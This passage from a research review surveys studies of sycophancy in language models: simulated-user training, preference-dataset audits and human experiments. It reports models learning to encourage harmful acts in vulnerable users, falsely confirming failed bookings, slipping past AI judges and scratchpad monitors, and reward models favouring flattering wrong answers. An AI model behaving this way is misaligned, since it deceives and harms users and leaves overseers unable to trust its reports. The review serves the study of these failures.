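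In one of its smaller experiments, the team removed all emoji from the text the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them, and trained the chat model for 120 steps. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chat model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. If agreement spreads the same way, which nobody has shown, developers would have to check the conversations they train on as well as the reward.

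### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out to find the worst that users' approval could teach a model, which neither Meta team had tried to do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they used language models in place of users. The models they trained are small and old by today's standards, but simulating users let them train repeatedly on approval alone, with no other reward to limit its effects. Doing this with real people would have been expensive and ethically doubtful.

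The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and about 130,000 opening situations written by another model. After each conversation, a simulated user rated the responses from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to produce more responses like those in the thumbs-up group and fewer like those in the thumbs-down group. They used a method called KTO, which suits this kind of feedback because it needs only good and bad examples, not pairs of answers to the same prompt. The updated model then held new conversations, and the cycle continued until the ratings stopped rising.

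In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling, theft or drinking, and approved of responses that supported what they wanted to do. The model learned to encourage these users. A pharmacist addicted to scratch cards said she was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more. The trained model called this "a temporary loan" and said it was proud of her.

In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever side the user was on, even when the user's views were extreme. Agreement there was already high before the training on thumbs ratings began, which fits the argument of *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning.

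A third group of users was undecided about trying something risky. The simulation gave everyone who went ahead a good experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead.

In the last setting, a tool for booking flights or restaurants kept failing. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to discourage people from taking the trip. This is deception rather than sycophancy, since the user has made no claim that needs correcting. But it is a more general problem for satisfaction metrics than flattery is, because even a level-headed user will approve of a booking confirmation they have no reason to doubt.

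These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues got similar results with three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters.

### Harm to two users in a hundred

Not everyone who talks to an assistant about a gambling problem wants encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Users they called gameable gave positive feedback to harmful responses, while the rest approved of sound advice. The model could see a short profile of each user, like the notes a memory feature keeps, and the profiles of gameable users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

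Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Telling each group what it approves of maximises total approval, so the good judgement of the other users did not protect the gameable ones.

The model could learn to target gameable users without the word "gullible". In another version, where half the users were gameable, their profiles mentioned a liking for red and everyone else's mentioned blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers also tried giving both groups identical opening messages, so that the model had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It responded harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of those with the others, so some users who wanted good advice got harmful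 responses by mistake.

This kind of harm is easy to miss in an average. If a model behaves badly with only 2 per cent of users, a reviewer who reads 100 random conversations will find about two bad ones, and those users will have approved of the model's behaviour. Their approval would count in the model's favour in an A/B test like the one that helped OpenAI decide to release its April 2025 update.

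Real conversations offer a partial check on these assumptions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism for such distortion in the moderate and severe cases.

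In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline. So at least some real users approve of the kind of response that was rewarded in the simulation, although users who choose to give feedback may be unusual. The study doesn't show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings caused any of these conversations. Its classifications are also approximate, because the AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but on a scale of only four levels.

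One in 300 is well below the 2 per cent in the simulation. Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the gameable group shrank, but vulnerable people don't necessarily reward bad advice. The share of gameable users is unknown and probably varies a lot between a coding tool and a companion app.

### What the safeguards missed

Williams and colleagues expected ordinary safety measures to fix much of this. They first mixed public safety data into every round of training. Even when this data made up three-quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

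They then had an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. They tried several versions of the judge, including one with a long list of principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. The filter often helped, but no version was best across all four settings.

With bookings, the filter made the problem harder to see. The model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking. The researchers had told the judge that users couldn't see the errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it let much of the subtler behaviour through.

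In the therapy setting, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. Many conversations failed the filter, but training still favoured the ones that users rated highest among those that passed. These borderline cases were enough to push the model towards harmful behaviour. A stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, which is now far behind the best models, would probably catch more of the steering in the booking conversations. It might not solve the problem in the therapy setting, because training can still reinforce conversations that barely pass, wherever the pass mark is set.

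Standard tests of sycophancy barely detected the effects of the training. The researchers used two public tests from 2023. In one, the model answers 1,070 quiz questions, with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a right or wrong answer, and the test measures how much the remark changes the model's accuracy. In the other, the model gives feedback on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the test measures whether the feedback becomes kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often did about as well as before. When only 2 per cent of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding safety data improved the scores of models that remained harmful in the therapy setting.

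These tests probably missed the problem because a quiz question contains none of the cues that set off the behaviour. The training had made the model defer only in some situations. OpenAI has promised to test for sycophancy before each release, but its tests can catch this kind of behaviour only if they include the situations that set it off. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting responses to the kinds of conversation used in training, which outsiders usually can't do because they don't have the conversations.

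Reading the model's reasoning did not help much either. The researchers gave a model trained with 10 per cent gameable users a hidden scratchpad and pressed it hard to examine its motives. Its reasoning nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so a monitor that relied on the scratchpad would often have judged the model to be a caring therapist. The reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its answers, since earlier research had found that written reasoning can be unfaithful.

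### How realistic the simulated users are

The simulation's main weakness is that the researchers told the simulated users what to like. For conversations about overspending, the researchers wrote that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend", and that other users would like it to tell them not to. They therefore assumed that some people reward harmful agreement, and showed what training on those people's rewards can do. The experiment can't measure how many such people there are.

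Williams and colleagues acknowledge this, and also concede that a booking tool which always fails and risky choices which always turn out well are unrealistic. They argue that they only need a small minority of real users to give feedback in this way. That is a fair defence of the claim that approval *can* teach targeted harm, but it leaves open whether approval would do so in a product with opposing rewards, such as Meta's, where helpfulness and safety together had at least three times the weight of hearts.

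Real feedback is also much sparser than in the simulation, where every conversation received a rating. Meta's users reacted to one message in a thousand, and its training set contained about 100,000 hearts. If 2 per cent of users were gameable and gave hearts as often as everyone else, they would have given about 2,000 of these. It is unknown whether a reward model could learn a separate pattern from 2,000 examples, though each would include up to ten turns of conversation to learn from.

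Later research gives more reason to distrust simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 real people who used an assistant to carry out tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, showed too little frustration and gave uniformly more positive feedback. More capable models weren't necessarily more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) also describes instruction-tuned models as poor proxies for people. If a company asked simulated users whether they were satisfied, to avoid the problems of real users' feedback, the answers would probably be too favourable.

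However, simulation may understate sycophancy in long conversations. *PRISM-X* (2026) studied personalised models with both real and simulated users. Real users and models reinforced each other's sycophancy as the conversation went on. Simulated users were more sycophantic from the start, but when they became even more so, the model became less sycophantic in its next turn. The conversations in the 2024 simulation lasted only one or two turns, too short for the mutual reinforcement seen with real users to develop.

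Companies that hold real feedback could learn a good deal without exposing anyone to a worse model. They could train a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then compare its scores for a reply that agrees with a mistaken user and one that corrects them. Sharma and colleagues did something similar with invented prompts and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. That model sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions.

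## What human preference data rewards

Williams and colleagues had to assume that some users reward harmful agreement. Several large preference datasets are public, so researchers can measure how often real people choose the more agreeable of two responses. On average, people slightly prefer the more agreeable response, but their preference when the user is wrong varies greatly between datasets.

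### Which features predicted people's choices

The idea that human ratings cause sycophancy was still mostly a hypothesis when Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked at the ratings themselves. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers pick the more helpful of two replies. For each pair, GPT-4 answered 23 questions, such as which reply was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated. The researchers coded each answer as +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. They then fitted a logistic regression:

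P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is the code for a feature, α is its regression weight, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns score differences into probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model. The regression correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of the choices that were not used to fit it. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72 per cent, so the 23 features probably leave out little that a reward model would learn.

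Each feature of a reply had only a small effect on whether people chose it. Other things being equal, a single feature could raise a reply's chance of being chosen from 50 per cent to about 56 at most, equivalent to a lead of roughly 0.24 points in a reward model's score. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances.

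The agreement feature is a loose measure of sycophancy. It covers matching a user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so a reply that gives a vegetarian a meatless recipe would score as agreeing. The labels also don't record whether the user was right. The regression holds truthfulness constant, which helps, but it assumes that each feature's effect doesn't depend on the others, so it can't show whether people like agreement less when the user is mistaken.

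### Correct answers against persuasive wrong ones

Sharma and colleagues also directly tested cases where the user is mistaken. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level included the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest included the belief that Georgia produces the most peaches in the United States.

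For each misconception, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* compared three replies to a user who believed it: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. Claude 2's reward model scored the persuasive reply above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above both, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive reply above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time.

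The researchers deliberately made the test hard. They drew 4,096 sycophantic replies to each misconception and kept the one that a related reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections. An ordinary assistant's sycophantic replies would be less polished. The reward model also did much better when the correction came with an explanation, which suggests that the 95 per cent figure is high in good part because the bare correction lacked one.

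Five crowdworkers then chose between the explained correction and the sycophantic reply in each pair. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and none of them was the user who held the belief. A worker who chose the sycophantic reply under those conditions was probably just persuaded by a good argument. A user who already believes the claim, or has a stake in it, might choose agreement more often, but the experiment did not include such users.

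### Softer wording in personal advice

Many personal questions have no correct answer to compare a reply with. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines social sycophancy as excessively preserving the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. The paper reports that preference datasets reward this behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, summarising the result, add that it holds across four datasets but the differences are small.

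An earlier version of the paper, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), compares face-saving in the preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, such as hedging. But they were not detectably more likely than the rejected ones to accept the user's framing of the problem, or to suggest only coping measures that leave the situation as it is.

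Researchers disagree about whether softer wording should count as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) objects that ELEPHANT's scoring treats warmth as a fault. In one of the paper's tests, cold replies written to score as low as possible on ELEPHANT's measures passed ELEPHANT, but most failed a separate check for well-judged validation.

The data may show no preference about framing simply because, in most pairs, neither reply questions the user's framing. On another set of advice questions, Cheng and colleagues found that models accepted the user's framing in 90 per cent of replies, compared with 60 per cent for human advisers. If a pair consists of two such model replies, independent of each other, both will accept the framing about 81 per cent of the time.

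### An audit that checks whether the user was right

Neither of these analyses of preference datasets separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built an AI judge to do that. It labels the validity of each claim in the user's message, then rates the response's agreeability on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6), regardless of whether the user was right. The judge combines the two labels to flag inappropriate agreement.

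To test the judge, three of the researchers labelled 299 responses by hand and discussed their disagreements. The judge agreed with the majority label on 275 (92 per cent). In all 24 mismatches, it flagged a response that most of the researchers had passed, so the absolute rates it produces are probably somewhat too high. It did about as well on 99 further cases whose labels experts had agreed on.

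The audit covers three datasets:

- **HH-RLHF**, the dataset from the 2023 analysis, in which crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request themselves.
- **Chatbot Arena**, an open website where members of the public vote between two responses, usually from different models.
- **Community Alignment**, in which annotators from five countries choose among four responses. Its designers wanted to study how values differ between people.

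The researchers kept only the conversations in which the user made at least one claim, about 42,000, and split the four-way choices into pairs. Their main figure is the margin between how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one and how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Margin (points) | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
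|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties were the most common result in every dataset, which brings the margins closer to zero. When one response was more agreeable than the other, people chose it about 59 per cent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52 per cent in Community Alignment. The 59 per cent is close to the made-up 60 per cent used earlier to illustrate the Bradley–Terry model. In that example the two answers were otherwise equal, but here the more agreeable response may also have been better in other ways.

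Two other AI judges graded many of the same pairs and found a positive margin in every dataset. But any two of the three judges gave the same verdict on which response was more agreeable, or whether they tied, only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single label.

### Where people favour agreement

If people generally prefer flattery, that preference should be clearest when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore split the margins by whether the user's claim was valid and by its subject.

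| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

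Many of the larger margins are for valid claims, where agreeing is the right answer. Preferred and rejected responses differed much less in inappropriate agreement than in agreeability. Preferred responses were flagged for inappropriate agreement more often than rejected ones, by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to contain over-correction, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So in all three datasets, people's choices discouraged wrongly contradicting the user slightly more than they encouraged wrongly agreeing.

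The researchers conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators like agreement and so teach models to flatter. They think preference data can encourage sycophancy, but only with particular combinations of claims, users and instructions.

That seems right for HH-RLHF, at least on moral questions, where the margin falls to 3.4 points when the claim is invalid. The simple story fits Chatbot Arena less well. The largest Arena margin in the table, 23.4 points, is for moral and interpersonal claims that the judge labelled invalid, which is where that story predicts a problem. The figure is imprecise. The paper publishes margins for any group with more than 100 comparisons, and a group that small would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, though even that would leave the figure clearly above zero.

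Community Alignment's low average also hides differences between types of claim. Among its annotators in the United States, the margin was +10.1 points for false factual claims and −14.2 for contested claims that users made about themselves. The first figure comes from only 375 comparisons, or about 125 original choices. Still, an average near zero can come from opposing preferences that cancel out, and a reward model may learn each of them separately.

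Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement because the claims are right, yet still teach a model to link agreement in general with reward. To avoid this, the reward model would have to learn to tell when the user is right, which is much harder than recognising agreement.

### Who is asked, and how

Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment differ by almost 26 points on invalid moral claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the two projects put people in different roles. Visitors to Chatbot Arena may vote for the answer they personally like, whereas Community Alignment annotators may judge the responses with values more in mind.

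That would fit John Schulman's suspicion that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the response. The results by stakes, meaning how much harm a mistake about the claim could do, would fit it too. As the stakes went from low to high, the margin for agreeable responses rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, where real users vote, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers of HH-RLHF. One explanation is that people are more careful with a stranger's serious problem than with their own, but the audit wasn't designed to test it.

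The preference for agreement also seems to depend on how the user asks. The audit rates each user's openness to criticism, and the preference was generally stronger when openness was low. In Chatbot Arena, when users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters slightly favoured the less agreeable response (a margin of −3.5 points), which suggests that some people who invite criticism do want it.

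The datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to support strong conclusions. Nearly 92 per cent of the HH-RLHF conversations include a factual claim, compared with 59 per cent in Community Alignment, which has far more claims about the user's own character. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users with low openness. The responses also came from different models. Three of the audit's authors helped build Community Alignment, the dataset with the best results. A better test would show the same pairs of responses to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers.

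Preference data also depends on which responses annotators can choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the paper behind Community Alignment, argues that a model's default responses to a prompt are too alike for annotators to express what they want. The responses in Community Alignment were therefore generated to differ from one another. Even so, about 70 per cent of the pairs in the audit tied on agreeability, so responses that express different values can still challenge the user to the same degree. To find out whether people will reward a correction, a company has to include one among the options.

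The same paper describes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. Those records could show whether a mild average preference for agreement is widespread or comes from a minority who strongly prefer it. That difference mattered a great deal in the simulation with gameable users.

None of the three datasets contains thumbs-up ratings from a commercial assistant. Chatbot Arena comes closest, but its visitors came to compare models, while someone who rates an answer in the middle of a conversation about their marriage sees only that answer. The thumbs data that OpenAI used in April 2025 could favour agreement more or less strongly than these datasets do, and only OpenAI can check.

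Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative annotators, then auditing and reweighting the data so that the pressure to agree is not concentrated in cases where the assistant should correct the user. The reweighting would depend on labels like those their own judge produced, so that judge's mistakes would affect the weights.

### From labels to trained models

The audit examined people's choices but did not train a model on them. Training favours whatever scores highest, so an average margin of a few points in the data can lead to a larger difference in the assistant's behaviour.

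*Don't Blame The Preferences* measures sycophancy before and after training on preference data in three families of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Across three benchmarks, sycophancy rose in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and stayed the same or fell in the other five. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after it.

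The preference data used to train these models leaned towards sycophancy. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, and in all three families the chosen responses lay further along it than the rejected ones. But training on those choices often did not make the models more sycophantic. One family's largest rise on the benchmark that tests agreement with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a later stage that rewarded automatically checkable answers.

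This is good evidence that preference data isn't the only cause of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule it out as one cause. All three model families learned directly from fixed pairs of responses. Training against a reward model lets an assistant search for new responses that score well, so a small bias can grow more. Human preferences may also have influenced the earlier stages of training, because much of the data that taught these models to follow instructions came from frontier models, which had themselves been trained on preferences.

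### User profiles

Besides preference data and an experiment in training with AI judges, Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the notes that many assistants keep about a user and place before the user's message. These notes can change an assistant's behaviour without further training.

The researchers used a language model to write 3,298 messages from invented people, each pressing the assistant to accept a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. When the sender's own profile came directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22 per cent to about 29. It rose in every model, but the increase varied widely. It was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

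Someone else's profile made little difference, so the presence of a profile doesn't by itself explain the rise. Extra text doesn't explain it either, because a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. When that conversation came between the matching profile and the message, the rate was only 2.42 points higher than with neither. Personal conversation without any profile raised the rate by about two points, even when it came from a different invented person.

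Real profiles would probably have a smaller effect. The model that wrote the messages was told to exploit some detail of the sender's life, such as expertise in an unrelated field, and real users reveal such details less clearly than invented ones. The messages also contained no valid claims, so the experiment could not show whether profiles reduce over-correction.

Better preference data might not change this effect. If annotators compare responses without seeing a profile, their choices contain no information about how a model should behave when it has one. The wide range across the 14 models suggests that training can make a model less sensitive to profiles, but the training examples would probably need to include profiles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that memory systems should summarise profiles differently, or leave them out, when a task calls for factual correction or warranted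 disagreement.

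## How people judge an assistant that agrees with them, at once and later

Preference datasets show which response people liked, but not how it affected them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. After discussing a quarrel with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced they had been right and less willing to make amends. They also gave that model higher ratings.

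### What "49 per cent more often" means

The paper, published in Science, is best known for finding that AI models affirm users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans do. This could mean a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If humans affirm an action 39 per cent of the time, the models would affirm it 58 per cent of the time on the first reading and 88 per cent on the second.

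The preprint supports the second reading, that the published 49 is in percentage points. In it, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared 11 models with human replies to 3,027 requests for advice. The humans affirmed what the person had done 39 per cent of the time. The models' average was 47 points higher, so they affirmed people more than twice as often. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The human rate for these posts is therefore zero by construction, while the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A relative increase from zero can't be calculated, so the 51 has to be in points. The average of 47 and 51 is 49, which is probably where the published number comes from.

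These rates exclude advice that took no clear side, which left fewer than 900 of the 3,027 responses for the typical model. On the Reddit posts, each model had to choose between two verdicts and could not fault both sides. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

The Decoder gives an example from the published study. Someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o said the person had done nothing wrong and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

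### Higher ratings and less willingness to apologise

The preprint describes two experiments on how such replies affect people. In one, 804 participants read a Reddit dispute and imagined that they were its author, whom the community had blamed. They then read either GPT-4o's reply, which took the author's side, or a rewritten reply that agreed with the community. In the other, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The published paper reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in all.

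Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been. They also said how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to improve the situation and change their behaviour. The researchers combined these answers into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict. The table shows how average answers in the sycophantic group differed from those in the other group.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
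|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Intention to use it again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, belief changed by about one point on a seven-point scale, and both willingness to repair and rated quality changed by about half a point.

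The ratings matter more here than the effect on apologies because they are what a company would see. In an A/B test between these two models, the sycophantic one would score higher on quality, trust and intended reuse, but the results wouldn't show that its users had become less willing to apologise. A larger trial would only make the company more confident in the wrong choice. Asking users whether the assistant was objective wouldn't help either, because participants described the sycophantic model as fair or unbiased about as often as the other model.

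It is less certain that the outcome was worse when people discussed their own conflicts, because nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. But the instructions fixed which side each model would take before it received the story, so neither model's judgement depended on what had happened. The researchers also measured only intentions and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

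A bigger problem is that the non-sycophantic model's instructions in the live experiment called the user's actions "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The differences between the two models therefore combine the effect of endorsement with the effect of condemnation. A model that said it had heard only one side might have received ratings as good as the sycophantic model's.

### Reward for flattery or penalty for criticism

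Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one. To produce the neutral replies, they had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then used a second call to the model to remove any validating language. In a study of 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral model. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but this result suggests that the condemning model accounted for part of the effect they found.

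The sycophantic model still got better ratings than the neutral one. Among 391 people who discussed a personal situation, those who talked to it reported more emotional support and more recognition of their strengths, but there was no detectable difference in the practical advice they reported. Another 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

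Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that making an assistant sycophantic did not increase users' satisfaction with it. They had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and one to put accuracy first while remaining respectful. Participants rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful than the other three.

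The researchers also tested whether each version kept to correct answers when a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version was right at the end 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary model 60 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 9 per cent. A company that chose by user satisfaction would have rejected the most reliable version and had little reason to prefer the ordinary model to the one that almost always gave in. The participants never saw those factual questions, so the study doesn't show that they would knowingly accept wrong answers.

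The two results are compatible if people mainly notice when validation is missing. Naveed and Fain's ordinary model already validated users in 78 per cent of its replies on the ELEPHANT tests, so instructing it to flatter them could add little. Ibrahim and colleagues had removed validation from their neutral model. If that explanation is right, satisfaction metrics may create little pressure to make a typical assistant more sycophantic, but strong pressure against making it less so.

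### When people notice

In some experiments sycophancy lowered trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. Participants guessed each answer first. They then had to consult a model on the first question and could choose whether to consult it on the others. Half were given ordinary ChatGPT, and 47 of those 50 used it and followed its answer every time. The other half were given a version instructed to agree with them, and only 29 of 50 did the same. Even 29 may overstate their trust, since following a model that agrees with you means keeping your own guess.

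Self-reported trust rose with ordinary ChatGPT and fell with the agreeable version, though the fall was statistically clear only among participants who had seen the right answers. Carro acknowledges that the agreement was highly exaggerated, and a model that only repeats a guess about Napoleon is obviously useless to someone who wants to check that guess.

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested agreement that was harder to spot. They asked 24 students who were fairly new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the first, but 17 did not notice that it was sycophantic. Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, although 24 people are too few to rule out a moderate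 difference.

One student blamed the poorer result on having asked irrelevant questions. Another refused to believe a correct diagnosis and then gave the corrective chatbot a low mark for reliability. But the students did rate the corrective chatbot higher for how much it had improved their results. They could see the program's performance figures, so their ratings of improvement showed a benefit that their reliability ratings had missed.

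People's judgments also depend on how the assistant agrees. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a model. It either moved towards their opinion or kept giving both sides, and either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. The table shows how authentic each version seemed to them on a seven-point scale.

| | Gave both sides | Adopted the user's view |
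|---|---|---|
| With praise | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Trust followed the same pattern. The effect is small and comes from a single topic, but it suggests that if a company responds to complaints about flattery by removing the compliments and leaving the agreement, its assistant may still be sycophantic and people may trust it more.

Outside the laboratory, people have more time to notice that an assistant is being sycophantic. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied posts and comments on Reddit's ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Some users had tested ChatGPT with deliberately bad ideas, compared it with other models or noticed that it reversed itself whenever they objected. They responded by writing instructions to make it more critical, skipping the compliments or switching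 to a competitor. One user had become convinced that a project would succeed, then abandoned it after realising that the encouragement was flattery.

Others valued the validation, particularly people dealing with trauma, isolation or poor mental health. In a rough word count, about 10 per cent of the discussion expressed positive sentiment about sycophancy and about 9.5 per cent expressed negative sentiment. People who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it already, so the forum can't be used to estimate how many users never notice it.

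Whether users trust an assistant less for agreeing with them seems to depend mainly on whether they can check the answer and how blatant the agreement is. It also depends on what they want. Someone checking a date needs a source that might contradict them, while someone describing a quarrel may want support and has no correct answer to check against. A company could therefore find that sycophancy lowers satisfaction with factual answers but raises it with personal advice, and an overall average would hide both effects.

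### Ratings after the outcome is known

If people approve of bad advice because they don't yet know how it will turn out, a company could ask them to judge it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea to develop a training method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

Their argument starts from the fact that the value of advice usually depends on what happens when the user acts on it. Somebody who rates the advice immediately has to forecast the outcome, and the assistant has just influenced that forecast. Let s stand for the facts, z for the user's state of mind after the conversation, and U(s, z) for the benefit the user can expect from what they then decide to do. In slightly simplified notation, the two kinds of rating estimate

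immediate value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z),

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a source that the assistant's reply cannot affect.

An assistant can earn a better rating by helping the user decide well, whether the user rates it immediately or later. With immediate ratings, it can also earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to the customer, buying an unsuitable one −1 and buying nothing 0. If the assistant falsely says that a set has 8K, and the customer is 90 per cent sure that it does, the expected benefit is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing and gets 0, so immediate feedback rewards the lie. Once the set arrives, the value of the lie falls to −1, which is below the 0 for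 telling the truth.

Liang and colleagues simulated outcomes because training on real ones would be slow and would expose people to harm. In their online shop, the chatbot knew the price and eight features of each of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, chose whether to buy, simulated the outcome and judged which of two conversations had been better. The researchers trained small Llama models on 10,000 of these comparisons, with or without the outcome.

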